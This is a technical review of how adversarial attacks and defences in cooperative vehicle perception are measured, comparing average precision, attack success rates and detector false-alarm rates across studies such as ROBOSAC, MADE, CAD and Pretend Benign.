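An attack on a cooperative system adds false data and also removes the attacker's honest data. Measuring average precision with the attacker silenced separates these effects, because an agent that only withholds its data cannot lower average precision below that score.

In their 2026 study of agents with different sensors, Wang and colleagues replaced the attacker's message with zeros on V2X-Real. They tested four systems, each with two combinations of sensors. The largest change in AP for vehicles was a fall from 0.734 to 0.723, and in two cases AP rose by 0.001. Any larger fall under attack on these systems therefore comes from the false data.

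The same result limits how well this benchmark can test defences. If losing the attacker's data barely lowers AP, a crude defence that drops this agent in every frame would look excellent. The agent probably added little to what the ego and the remaining agents already had. In half of the tests it contributed camera data, and Wang and colleagues note that their camera network was a poor 3D detector by itself. Sharing can still be useful on V2X-Real, since fusion clearly raised AP for cars in the dataset's own benchmark.

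A message of zeros also differs from no message because it still goes through the merging step. If the method takes plain averages, the zeros dilute the other agents' features. A careful study would report which it used.

Comparing average precision under attack with average precision under random noise of the same size shows whether the attack's design matters. Tu and colleagues allowed each number in the message to change by up to 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect on detection, but the designed changes severely degraded it, so the harm came from their design.

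Wang and colleagues allowed much larger changes, scaled to the ego's own features. At their lower budget, a number in the message can change by about as much as the ego's own value at the same place. Random noise at that budget cut the AP@0.5 of HEAL, a system that trains each new type of agent to send features in a common format, from 0.866 to 0.744. At a budget 50% larger, noise cut it to 0.400. An attack that reduced HEAL's AP@0.5 to 0.40 at the larger budget would therefore be no more effective than random noise.

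The effect of noise varies widely between systems and datasets. On V2X-Real, HEAL with LiDAR on both sides fell only from 0.744 to 0.713 and 0.618 at the two budgets. On the simulated data where HEAL lost more than half its score, CodeFilling, which replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, fell from 0.876 to 0.873 and 0.872. So one system's score under noise does not predict another's, even at the same nominal budget.

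Wang and colleagues ran both controls in one test, in which they added a new type of LiDAR agent to HEAL. The clean AP was 0.915. Silencing the new agent lowered it to 0.901, while noise lowered it to 0.765 at the lower budget and 0.441 at the higher one. For this system, a message full of random errors is far worse than no message, and an attacker needs no skill to send one.

### The price of a defence when nobody attacks

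Presumably, all the collaborators are honest most of the time. A defence that sometimes excludes them by mistake then lowers accuracy without any benefit. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss by running MADE, which tests each collaborator for consistency with the ego, without any attack. AP@0.5 fell only slightly on V2X-Sim, from 61.82 to 61.10, but on DAIR-V2X it fell from 64.97 to 60.58. Cooperation adds only 5.5 points on DAIR-V2X, so this 4.4-point loss removes about four fifths of its benefit.

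ROBOSAC, which Zhao and colleagues ran for comparison, showed the opposite pattern on DAIR-V2X. It did not reduce average precision without an attack, but under the three attack strengths it scored 47.75, 42.19 and 42.84, well below the 59.43 that the ego vehicle achieved alone. On V2X-Sim, it reduced average precision by 2.3 points without an attack.

Which profile is better depends on how common attacks are. On DAIR-V2X at the middle strength, MADE loses 4.39 points in honest conditions and gains 22.60 under attack, compared with no defence. If AP behaved like an average over frames, MADE would score higher overall than no defence once attacks affected more than about 16% of frames. On V2X-Sim, the same calculation gives about 3%. These break-even points count every detection equally, and a single missed pedestrian may matter more than many slightly worse frames, so they don't justify leaving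 a system undefended where attacks are rarer. But they do show why a defence's score under attack should be reported with its score in honest conditions.

### How many agents, and how many of them malicious

Tu and colleagues tested their attack on V2VNet, a detector that merges feature maps with a small network built around averaging. They took LiDAR recordings from real drives and simulated what other vehicles in each scene would have seen. They grouped the results by the number of agents, including the ego and the attacker. All scores are AP@0.7 on a scale from 0 to 100.

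| Agents | All honest | One attacker | Points lost | Median merging, all honest | Median merging, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 7.55 | 74.64 | 82.11 | 12.80 |
| 4 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 37.62 | 87.12 | 67.70 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 76.18 | 16.76 | 90.75 | 86.30 |

The same attack on the same detector reduces AP to 7.55 with two agents but only to 76.18 with six. Under plain averaging, the attacker supplies half of the merged features with two agents and a sixth with six. The 7.55 figure applies only when the attacker is the ego's sole collaborator. The published tables include no ego-only AP, so they don't show whether sharing was still worthwhile with six agents.

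The last two columns come from a version that takes the median of the incoming features instead of their mean, which reduces the effect of a single extreme value. The recovery is 7% with two agents, 41% with four and 60% with six. The median works poorly with two agents because there is no honest majority. It also discards information, which lowered the score with all agents honest by 2.8 points with four agents and 2.2 points with six. The choice of merging method matters as much as the number of agents. When Tu and colleagues replaced V2VNet's merging network with a plain average, the score with six agents and one attacker was 41.77 instead of 76.18.

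More attackers do more harm, especially if they coordinate their messages. With six agents, three of them malicious, AP was 51.58 when the attackers worked separately and 35.13 when they coordinated. With four agents, two of them malicious, AP was 39.02 and 28.31 respectively.

Giving the share of malicious agents is not enough to make a result comparable. In each of the following cases half of the agents are malicious, and where there are several attackers they coordinate:

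- With one attacker among two agents, AP was 7.55.
- With two attackers among four agents, it was 28.31.
- With three attackers among six agents, it was 35.13.

The ego has no honest collaborator in the first case, one in the second and two in the third. A study should therefore state how many collaborators are honest, how many are malicious, and whether its totals include the ego. For example, Li and colleagues count five collaborators besides the ego, while Tu and colleagues include the ego in their totals.

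The number of attackers matters for adversarial training too. With four agents, a detector that Tu and colleagues trained against one attacker scored 90.00 when it faced one. This is a recovery of just over 100%, which is possible because the training also slightly raised the score with no attack, from 89.93 with ordinary training to 90.09. Against three coordinated attackers, the same detector scored 75.28. A detector trained against three attackers scored 88.51 in that case, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training when there was no attack, scoring 89.55.

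Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of malicious agents, with three collaborators on V2X-Sim. Most of their scores are for defended systems, and only the "no defence" columns below give the raw effect of the attack. The first row uses a change limit of 0.1.

| Malicious collaborators | No defence, separate | No defence, coordinated | MADE, separate | MADE, coordinated | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
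| 1 of 3 | 36.36 | – | 58.49 | – | 59.76 |
| 2 of 3 | 21.55 | 20.20 | 55.98 | 53.79 | 57.40 |
| 3 of 3 | 15.76 | 14.35 | 48.51 | 43.97 | 49.56 |

The oracle column shows how much of the benefit of collaboration a perfect defence retains. Measured against the ego-only score of 49.56, this is 83% with one malicious collaborator, 64% with two and none with three. MADE retains 73% with one, and 52% with two that work separately.

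A simpler variant of MADE, which needs no earlier data from honest agents, scored 45.89 against one malicious collaborator, 34.90 against two and 23.85 against three, with the attackers acting separately. Each score is higher than with no defence but lower than the ego alone, and all three are low enough to be mistaken for undefended results.

Coordination barely changes the undefended scores in this test, probably because they are already so low, but it lowers MADE's score by 4.5 points when all three collaborators are malicious. MADE's recovery is then 62%, but its score of 43.97 is 5.6 points below what the ego would score by ignoring all its collaborators.

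## Why can an attack succeed while average precision barely moves?

Average precision (AP) summarises every detection in a test set, but an attacker may need to change only a few of them. Suppose a test has 2,000 frames with 15 objects in each, and the ego finds all 30,000. If an attacker hides one car in ten consecutive frames, recall falls from 100% to 99.97%, so AP barely changes. At ten frames per second, the car is missing for one second, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. If the ego needed to brake during that second, the attack can cause a crash.

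A ghost car in each of the same ten frames would again lower AP by only about 0.03 points, even if all ten ghosts outranked every correct box. Precision at the end of the list would be 30,000 ÷ 30,010, and interpolation would apply that value to the whole curve. This loss is smaller than the noise in some experiments. When Wang and colleagues repeated an evaluation on V2X-Real without any attack, AP changed by up to 0.05 points because their graphics processors do not give exactly the same result every time.

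Testing only the attacked frames removes part of this dilution. The hidden car is then one of 15 objects in every frame, so recall falls by 1/15, or 6.7 points, which is still a modest drop for an attack that worked every time. One missing object lowered AP far more at the four-object crossing only because that scene had so few objects.

### High success rates with small changes in AP

Zhang and colleagues measured both attack success and average precision for targeted attacks, which spoof or remove an object at a chosen place. They used 300 OPV2V scenarios for spoofing and 300 for removal. Each scenario had ten consecutive frames, three to five connected vehicles, and a target within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. They also ran the untargeted attack of Tu and colleagues.

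| Attack | Fusion | Goal | Success | Average IoU with target | Change in AP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Early | Spoofing | 86.0% | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| Targeted | Early | Removal | 87.3% | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| Targeted | Intermediate | Spoofing | 90.0% | 0.46 | −2.0 |
| Targeted | Intermediate | Removal | 99.3% | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| Untargeted | Intermediate | Spoofing | 21.7% | 0.01 | −62.8 |
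| Untargeted | Intermediate | Removal | 14.0% | 0.47 | −61.8 |
| False box | Late | Spoofing | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0 |

The targeted attacks on early and intermediate fusion succeeded in 86 to 99% of cases, while AP fell by only 0.4 to 3.9 points. The untargeted attack cut AP by more than 60 points but hit the chosen target in only 14 to 22% of cases. It caused an average of 56.2 false positives and 3.6 misses per frame, most of them away from the target. Ranked by AP, it would be by far the strongest attack in the table. The highest success rate is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives 93.0% rather than 99.3% for what appears to be the same removal attack.

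The AP changes are small partly because Zhang and colleagues computed them outside the attacked region, so the ghost or the missing car did not count. This explains the zero change for late fusion, where a false box appeared in the intended place 98.7% of the time and no other detection was affected. The AP column therefore measures side effects. These are larger under intermediate fusion because the network's later layers spread a local change in the feature map to neighbouring cells. OPV2V has about 20 labelled vehicles per frame, so counting a removed target would add roughly five points to the drop in AP.

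Dilution alone would probably have kept the changes in AP small. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios, with a definition of the AP change that does not exclude the target. Its targeted attacks succeeded in 92 to 98% of cases but lowered AP by only 1.8 to 4.2 points.

AP is a poor guide to success even among versions of one attack. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of a removal attack on early fusion that each lowered AP by 0.09 points, but one succeeded in 5.3% of scenarios and the other in 62.3%. In a spoofing attack on intermediate fusion, the version that lowered AP by 2.0 points succeeded more often (90.0%) than the version that lowered it by 5.4 points (56.7%). For a targeted attack, a small change in AP away from the target is a sign of precision and makes the attack harder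 to notice.

### What counts as a success

Zhang and colleagues judge an attack by the predicted box that overlaps the target region most. Spoofing succeeds if that box's IoU with the region is above zero, and removal succeeds if the IoU is exactly zero. A study could instead require an IoU of 0.5 or 0.7, as AP does. The table below applies all three rules to a target 4 metres long and 2 metres wide.

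| Best box near the target | IoU | Spoofing succeeds under | Removal succeeds under |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no rule | all three rules |
| 1 m to one side | 0.33 | any overlap | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 0.5 m to one side | 0.60 | any overlap and 0.5 | 0.7 only |
| Exactly on the target | 1.00 | all three rules | no rule |

A stricter overlap threshold makes spoofing harder and removal easier. At a threshold of 0.7, an attack that only shifts a car's box half a metre sideways counts as removing the car, although the ego vehicle still detects an object there. The any-overlap rule therefore makes removal harder and spoofing easier. A study that uses one threshold for both goals should not treat their success rates as equally hard to reach.

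The average IoU values give a rough check on how much the spoofing results depend on the rule for counting a success. Spoofing attempts on intermediate fusion had an average IoU of 0.46, so at most 66% of them can have reached 0.7, and the 90.0% success rate would fall to 66% or less at that threshold. For early fusion, the same calculation lowers 86.0% to at most 79%. The untargeted attack had an average IoU of only 0.01, so it would lose nearly all its spoofing successes even at a threshold of 0.5. It creates dozens of ghosts in every frame, and some touch the target region by chance.

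The ghosts in early fusion had an average confidence of 0.38, compared with 0.71 in intermediate fusion. A planner that ignored boxes below 0.5 would probably discard many of the early-fusion ghosts, but the any-overlap rule counts them all.

Tao and colleagues define success more broadly, counting any attempt that misleads the ego's perception, for instance by making it detect an absent object or miss a real one. They set no overlap threshold. By this standard, the untargeted attack succeeded every time and lowered AP by 62.7 points. Zhang and colleagues had measured almost the same AP loss on the same scenarios, but success rates of only 14 and 22%, most likely because they required the error to occur at the chosen target.

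The denominator matters too. Wang and colleagues call an object detected if a predicted box matches it with an IoU of at least 0.5, seen from above. Their removal success is the share of objects detected without the attack that the ego misses under it:

removal success = (objects detected before the attack and missed under it) ÷ (objects detected before the attack)

On simulated data, HEAL detected 88.4% of objects without an attack and 21.5% under the attack that Wang and colleagues propose. The ego vehicle lost 67 of every 100 true objects, which is 76 of every 100 that it had been detecting. If a study counted every missed object as removed, an attack that did nothing would appear to remove about 12% of objects, because HEAL misses that many without an attack. The error would be much larger for pedestrians, whom detectors often miss even when there is no attack.

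A success rate per frame also differs from a success rate per attempt. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and frames are independent. It would then hide the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and in at least one of them almost 100% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since an attack that works in one frame usually works in the next, but a success rate is still hard to interpret unless the study states how long the error had to last.

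Attacks with the same success rate can target different numbers of objects. *From Threat to Trust* (2025) reports 99% success for the SOMBRA attack, both when it removes one chosen object and when it removes many at once. In a scene with 20 objects, removing one would barely lower average precision, while removing many would bring it close to zero.

The confidence the network assigns at the true objects' positions can also be a misleading measure of an attack, though researchers sometimes use it because the attack tries to reduce it. On HEAL, one attack reduced the average confidence there to 0.132 and left AP at 0.275, while another reduced confidence only to 0.143 but left AP lower, at 0.201. The first attack suppressed the feature-map cells assigned to the object but left the surrounding cells largely untouched. Wang and colleagues explain that these neighbouring cells can still produce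 a box for the same object.

### Who could see the missing object

Removal matters most for objects that the ego cannot see itself, so Wang and colleagues split their results by which agents could see each object. An agent counted as seeing an object if at least one of its laser points fell inside the object's true box. Their own attack, HetPoison, uses a network trained in advance to produce each false message in about two milliseconds. The other main attack they compared uses the true labels to search for a new message in every frame, which takes seconds.

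The table gives the percentage of previously detected objects that each attack removed on OPV2V-H, a version of OPV2V with mixed sensors. The attacks were run at the lower of two limits on how much a message may change. Besides HEAL and CodeFilling, the table covers STAMP, which translates features through a shared format; GenComm, which rebuilds features from a short message; and UniTrans, which translates features with a transformer network.

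| System | Attack | All objects | Seen by ego only | Seen by collaborators only | Seen by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | Search | 54.8 | 23.7 | 90.9 | 55.2 |
| HEAL | HetPoison | 75.7 | 38.9 | 89.2 | 76.3 |
| STAMP | Search | 70.3 | 31.8 | 80.5 | 70.8 |
| STAMP | HetPoison | 90.8 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| CodeFilling | Search | 6.9 | 2.6 | 90.7 | 6.3 |
| CodeFilling | HetPoison | 18.2 | 13.1 | 98.2 | 17.7 |
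| GenComm | Search | 39.9 | 30.3 | 99.1 | 39.6 |
| GenComm | HetPoison | 8.2 | 2.1 | 88.8 | 7.7 |
| UniTrans | Search | 77.9 | 63.9 | 93.3 | 78.0 |
| UniTrans | HetPoison | 75.2 | 32.3 | 83.9 | 75.8 |

Every attack removed at least 80% of the objects that only collaborators saw, even when it removed few objects overall. Wang and colleagues state the same range, 80 to 100%, for the real recordings in V2X-Real, though the breakdown they publish is for the simulated data. The attacks differed mainly on objects that the ego vehicle also saw. To remove those, the false features have to outweigh the ego vehicle's own evidence, which they did for 6% of objects in one case and 92% in another.

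CodeFilling resists attacks well by most measures. The search lowered its AP only from 0.876 to 0.800 and removed 6.9% of detected objects. But it erased nine in ten of the objects that only collaborators could see, so the vehicle could miss a pedestrian behind a truck despite CodeFilling's good overall score.

Objects that only collaborators can see barely affect the total because there are so few of them. In the test set for CodeFilling, 28,493 objects were visible to both sides, 587 to the ego only and 1,638 to collaborators only. The ego had detected few of the 1,638 even before the attack. The search removed 6.9% of all detected objects, 6.3% of those seen by both sides and 90.7% of those seen only by collaborators. These rates imply that objects seen only by collaborators made up less than 1% of all detections, so erasing all of them would lower recall by less than a percentage point.

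The number is probably low partly because the collaborator in this test used a camera. Wang and colleagues judged what it could see by the points from a laser scanner on the same vehicle, and a camera detector may miss an object that a scanner hits. The removal rates for hidden objects are therefore based on a small sample. Removing these objects also takes little skill, since a collaborator that stopped sending data would make many of them disappear. Removing an object that the ego sees for itself is better evidence of a strong attack, though removing a hidden one may be more dangerous.

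Separating the objects in the same way also changes how effective a defence appears. When Wang and colleagues added ROBOSAC to STAMP, HetPoison's overall removal success fell from 91% to 15%, but for objects seen only by collaborators it rose from 88% to 98%. ROBOSAC selects collaborators that agree with the ego, and the ego has no evidence about these objects. LUCIA, which gives less weight to suspicious features, lowered the removal rate for these objects to 66%, but it produced 5.6 false positives per frame, compared with 4.2 without an attack.

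### The same AP from misses and from ghosts

AP falls both when the ego vehicle misses objects and when it reports objects that don't exist, so the same AP can describe very different failures. Suppose a test has 100 true objects. Under one attack, the ego finds 20 and reports nothing false. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.2, so AP is 0.2. Under another attack, the ego finds all 100 but also reports 400 false objects, spread evenly through the confidence ranking. Precision is then about 0.2 at every recall level, so AP is again about 0.2. The first failure may lead to a collision and the second to constant braking.

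Wang and colleagues' results include real cases of this. The rows below come from OPV2V-H, except the last two, which come from V2X-Real with laser scanners on both sides. All the attacks use the larger limit on changes.

| System | Attack | AP@0.5 | Recall | Detected objects removed | False positives per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | None | 0.899 | 92% | – | 4.2 |
| STAMP | Search | 0.022 | 19% | 79% | 32.5 |
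| STAMP | HetPoison | 0.032 | 5% | 95% | 1.7 |
| UniTrans | None | 0.882 | 90% | – | 5.3 |
| UniTrans | Search | 0.018 | 21% | 77% | 51.4 |
| UniTrans | HetPoison | 0.078 | 14% | 85% | 14.0 |
| CodeFilling (real data) | None | 0.746 | 79% | – | 6.6 |
| CodeFilling (real data) | HetPoison | 0.690 | 77% | 4% | 36.6 |

On STAMP, the two attacks leave AP at 0.022 and 0.032, which would look equivalent in most papers. Under the search, the ego still finds 19% of objects but reports 32.5 false ones per frame. Under HetPoison, it finds only 5% and reports fewer false objects than with no attack. A nearly empty output may be harder for an operator or a simple alarm to recognise as an attack, because it resembles the output for an empty road.

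On UniTrans, AP and removal success rank the two attacks in opposite orders. The search appears stronger by AP, but HetPoison removes more objects. Both attacks were designed to remove objects, so removal success is the fairer comparison here. The search's AP is lower because it also creates many ghosts, which are an unintended side effect.

The CodeFilling result is the clearest case of an attack doing great harm while AP changes little. HetPoison added 30 false positives to every frame, but AP fell by less than six points and recall by two. Most of the false positives probably had low confidence and ranked below the correct boxes, so a planner might ignore many of them. When Wang and colleagues trained the attack three times, the number of false positives varied from 29 to 42 per frame, so a single run would not have given a reliable count.

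A low starting score can also make a nearly complete failure look like a small drop in AP. When HetPoison attacked HEAL on V2X-Real at the lower limit, AP for vehicles fell from 0.744 to 0.290 and AP for pedestrians from 0.086 to 0.018. The pedestrian score fell by only 0.068, but that was 79% of its starting value, compared with 61% for vehicles.

### Attacks where the ego cannot check

An attacker who knows that the ego compares messages with its own view can put the errors where the ego has no view. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that keeps the malicious message in agreement with the ego wherever the ego has good evidence, and concentrates the false content where it has little. Earlier attacks changed the shared features everywhere and produced many false positives, which consistency checks detected easily.

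They tested it on V2V4Real alongside several other attacks and against two defences, ROBOSAC and their own method, FLD. The table includes Tu and colleagues' attack for comparison.

| Attack | AP@0.3, no defence | AP@0.5, no defence | AP@0.3, ROBOSAC | AP@0.5, ROBOSAC | Success against ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | – |
| Tu and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0% |
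| Pretend Benign | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 98% |

Without a defence, *Pretend Benign* lowers average precision more than any other attack tested at an overlap threshold of 0.3 but less than any other at 0.5, so a paper that reported only AP@0.5 would have ranked it last. The older attack seems to have left many boxes close enough to count as correct at 0.3 but not at 0.5, while *Pretend Benign* made more objects disappear or added more ghost objects. With ROBOSAC, *Pretend Benign* is the stronger of the two at both thresholds, because the defence stopped the older attack but did not weaken *Pretend Benign*. Against FLD, *Pretend Benign* succeeded in 83% of cases.

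"Success" in this table seems to mean getting past the defence, since the paper gives a success rate only where there is a defence. A follow-up, *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), calls this the defence-bypass rate and defines it as the share of attacked cases in which the ego accepts the malicious collaborator. The rate needs to be read alongside a measure of harm, because it does not require the ego to make any detection error, and an honest collaborator would score very well on it. When the original attack targeted a detector different from the one it was built for, AP@0.7 fell from 0.81 to 0.76 in one pairing and from 0.89 to 0.50 in another. A high bypass rate would matter far less in the first pairing than in the second.

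Blind-spot attacks are arguably less dangerous because their errors tend to lie far from the ego. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their scenarios, the honest vehicles together could see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the ego and 99.9% within 10 metres, so an attacker who needs a place hidden from all of them would usually have to choose one further away. AP does not account for an error's distance from the ego, and only about an eighth of the standard OPV2V scoring area lies within 30 metres. Distant errors can therefore lower AP a lot while posing little immediate danger, whereas a targeted attack on a nearby car can be dangerous but barely change AP.

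The distance of the errors from the ego depends on the system under attack. HetPoison removed 5.9% of the objects that CodeFilling had detected within 20 metres and 37.0% of those beyond 40 metres. On HEAL, it removed 78.7% of the near objects and 69.9% of the far ones.

The reply also depends on whose views are used for checking. The coverage figures of Zhang and colleagues combine the views of all honest vehicles, but ROBOSAC compares messages with what the ego detects alone, and the ego's blind spots can be close. Even combined views leave gaps that an attacker can look for. Tao and colleagues placed their ghosts within a zone of 20 by 20 metres, close enough for a false object to affect driving, and chose positions where the honest vehicles' views were weakest. CAD, which uses combined views, caught 32% of these ghosts, compared with 84% for an earlier attack that did not choose its positions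 this way. The pedestrian behind the parked truck may be only ten metres from the ego and, if the oncoming car is absent, hidden from every honest vehicle.

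## How is a defence scored when it must pick out the attacker?

Many defences calculate how suspicious a message looks and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Two rates describe how well the alarms work:

true positive rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

false positive rate = honest cases flagged ÷ all honest cases

When scoring the defence, a positive is an alarm the defence raises rather than a bounding box the detector predicts. A ghost car in the ego vehicle's output is a false positive for the detector, but the defence scores a true positive if it flags the message that caused it.

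Suppose three attacks have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five honest cases have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and accuses more honest agents:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest case. In the example, this holds for 12 of the 15 pairs, so the area is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

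Much of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds with too many false alarms for any vehicle to use. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, usually at 5%, and report the share of attacks caught at that rate. With a 5% false positive rate, a defence that raised alarms at random would catch 5% of attacks.

The unit behind these percentages matters as much as the threshold. If a defence flags the malicious car at the crossing in one of ten attacked frames, it has caught 100% of the attackers but only 10% of the attacked frames. Five defences illustrate how much the units vary:

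| Defence | What it judges | What its published rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | A group of collaborators | Frames in which the ego finds an agreeing group in time |
| MADE | One collaborator | Malicious collaborators flagged |
| CAD | A patch of ground | Attacks with an alarm at the target, and separately all detection errors in the frame |
| LUCIA | One collaborator's whole feature map | Frames in which the ego still detects the target |
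| PoseGuard | One object | Attacked objects flagged at 5% false alarms |

### Searching for a group that agrees

With ROBOSAC, the ego first detects objects alone. It then draws a random group of collaborators, merges their feature maps with its own and detects again. If the two sets of boxes overlap enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise it draws another group and tries again, until it runs out of attempts.

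Li and colleagues derive how many attempts the ego needs. If a share η of the collaborators is malicious and the ego wants s of them, they put the chance of a clean draw at (1 − η)^s. To find a clean group with probability p, the ego then needs

N = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)

attempts, rounded up. With one attacker in five, three partners wanted and p = 0.99, N is 7.

The formula treats each pick as independent, but the ego cannot pick the same car twice. If it must pick four partners from five cars and one is malicious, only one of the five possible groups is clean, so the chance of picking it is 20%, while the formula gives 41%. The table compares the 99% that the formula predicts with the exact probability and with what Li and colleagues measured.

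| Attackers among 5 | Partners wanted | Attempts allowed | Exact odds of success | Measured success | Exact average attempts | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 97% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 87% | 89% | 5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86% | 86% | 10 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 94% | 97% | 10 | 8.3 |

The measured rates follow the exact odds closely, which suggests that the agreement test almost never failed. The success rate therefore mostly reflects luck in drawing cars, and is weak evidence of how well ROBOSAC recognises a less obvious attack. The rate can even rise when the defence fails. In this test a frame counts as a success if the ego reaches agreement within N attempts, so an attacker whose message agrees with the ego's own view would pass on the first draw and be counted as a success. Li and colleagues warned that subtle attacks might get through, though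 they knew of none in 2023, and the *Pretend Benign* attack has since done so.

Each attempt also takes time. On the hardware used, the ego needed 17 milliseconds to detect objects alone and 27 to test each group. The data had five frames a second, which left time for about seven attempts per frame. Ten frames a second would leave time for three, and with three attempts the ego found three honest partners in 77% of frames.

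The ego also has to know the share of attackers. Li and colleagues estimate it with a search that took 8.2 attempts on average with one attacker among five. *From Threat to Trust* objects that knowing the share is unrealistic in traffic, where vehicles join and leave all the time.

### Testing each collaborator separately

MADE avoids relying on chance by pairing the ego with one collaborator at a time and running two tests. The first, match loss, compares the ego's own boxes with those it gets after adding the collaborator's data. The loss is high if the ego's original boxes move or lose confidence. Extra boxes do not raise the loss, which is sensible because honest collaborators are supposed to add objects, but an attack that only adds a ghost car would therefore pass this test.

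The second test examines how the collaborator changes the merged feature map. It passes the change through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore the changes that honest agents make. A large restoration error suggests that the change is unlike those from honest agents.

MADE converts each loss into a p-value by comparing it with stored honest examples:

p = (1 + honest examples with at least this loss) ÷ (1 + all honest examples)

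If 19 of 1,000 honest examples have a loss at least as large as the one observed, p is 20 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.02. MADE flags the collaborator if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. This rule, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is meant to keep false alarms near 5% even though the collaborator is tested twice.

Zhao and colleagues report both rates per collaborator on V2X-Sim, with one malicious agent among three. The last column shows the ego's final AP@0.5. For comparison, the oracle defender scored 59.8.

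| Test | Limit on change | True positive rate | False positive rate | AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match loss only | 0.05 | 66.7% | 15.0% | 56.6 |
| Match loss only | 0.1 | 96.3% | 13.8% | 57.7 |
| Match loss only | 0.2 | 96.5% | 12.4% | 57.8 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.05 | 25.5% | 2.5% | 54.8 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.1 | 73.3% | 1.8% | 54.5 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.2 | 82.5% | 1.5% | 50.4 |
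| Both (MADE) | 0.05 | 59.3% | 7.6% | 56.9 |
| Both (MADE) | 0.1 | 95.8% | 6.9% | 58.5 |
| Both (MADE) | 0.2 | 94.7% | 5.5% | 58.4 |

With the reconstruction test alone, the detection rate more than triples as the attack gets stronger, but AP falls by 4.4 points because each missed attacker does far more damage. Judged only by detection rates, the ego would seem safest under the strongest attack.

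False alarms also lower AP. At a limit of 0.1, match loss alone and MADE detect almost the same share of attackers, but MADE flags half as many honest agents and its AP is 0.8 points higher.

At a false positive rate of 6.9% per collaborator, the ego wrongly drops at least one of three honest collaborators in 1 − 0.931³, or 19%, of frames, if the errors are independent. The rate also depends on where the honest examples come from. Zhao and colleagues collected them in scenes with two or three agents and tested in scenes with four. This difference may be why match loss alone, presumably with the same 5% target, produced 12 to 15% false alarms.

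### Comparing detections with the ground

CAD needs more from its participants than the other defences do. Every vehicle removes the ground points from its scan, clusters the remaining points into objects, and maps the occupied, free and unknown areas. It marks everything beyond about 50 metres as unknown, because points are too sparse there. The vehicles exchange these maps and correct them for the movement of objects between scans.

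The ego vehicle then looks for ground that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It treats that ground as unknown unless its own map covers it. Next, it compares the merged map with its final detections. A detection box on free ground suggests spoofing, and an occupied patch without a box suggests removal. CAD ignores conflicts below a minimum area. All this took 92 milliseconds on a computer in a car, just under the 100 available at ten frames a second.

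Zhang and colleagues, who proposed CAD, published two kinds of detection rate for it. The first is the share of attack scenarios in which CAD raises an alarm at the target. The second covers the whole frame and counts every detection error, including those unrelated to the attack.

| Attack | Alarm at the target | True positive rate, whole frame | False positive rate, whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
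| Spoofing, early fusion | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Removal, early fusion | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Spoofing, intermediate fusion | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Removal, intermediate fusion | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |

CAD caught more than 80% of removal attacks, but its whole-frame rate was about 40% because detectors miss many cars even without an attack. Most of these cars are too far away for the maps to cover, so CAD has nothing to compare. Suppose an attacker removes 10 nearby cars and the detector misses another 15 in the distance. If CAD catches 8 of the first group and 2 of the second, it has found 80% of the attacks but only 40% of the 25 missing cars. Spoofing shows no such gap, presumably because the detector rarely reports nonexistent distant cars without an attack.

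The gap is even wider for the untargeted attack of Tu and colleagues. CAD raised an alarm in every attacked frame, but its true positive rate was only 34 to 40% because many of the false boxes lay outside the maps.

Confusing the two rates can make a defence look much worse than it is. *From Threat to Trust* states that CAD detects only around 40% of removal attacks, but this is the whole-frame rate. The CAD paper's abstract gives a third detection rate, 91.5% of attacks at a 3% false positive rate, which is higher than any of the target rates above.

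CAD's minimum area makes small objects harder to judge. The true positive rate for spoofed pedestrians was 78.4%, close to the rate for cars, but the false positive rate rose to 14.5% because an ordinary map error can be as large as a pedestrian.

### Trust without a verdict

LUCIA does not decide who is malicious. It shrinks each agent's feature map by averaging neighbouring cells, and adds up how far each map lies from all the others. The trust score is

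trust = 1 − softmax(sum of distances)

where softmax turns the sums into positive shares that add up to 1 and exaggerates the differences between them. If three agents have distance sums of 2, 2 and 4, their trust scores are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.21. The ego then multiplies the attention it pays to each agent's features by that agent's trust. The check is cheap because it uses only data that the agents already share. But it needs at least three agents. With two, both have the same distance to each other, so both get 0.5 whichever of them is malicious.

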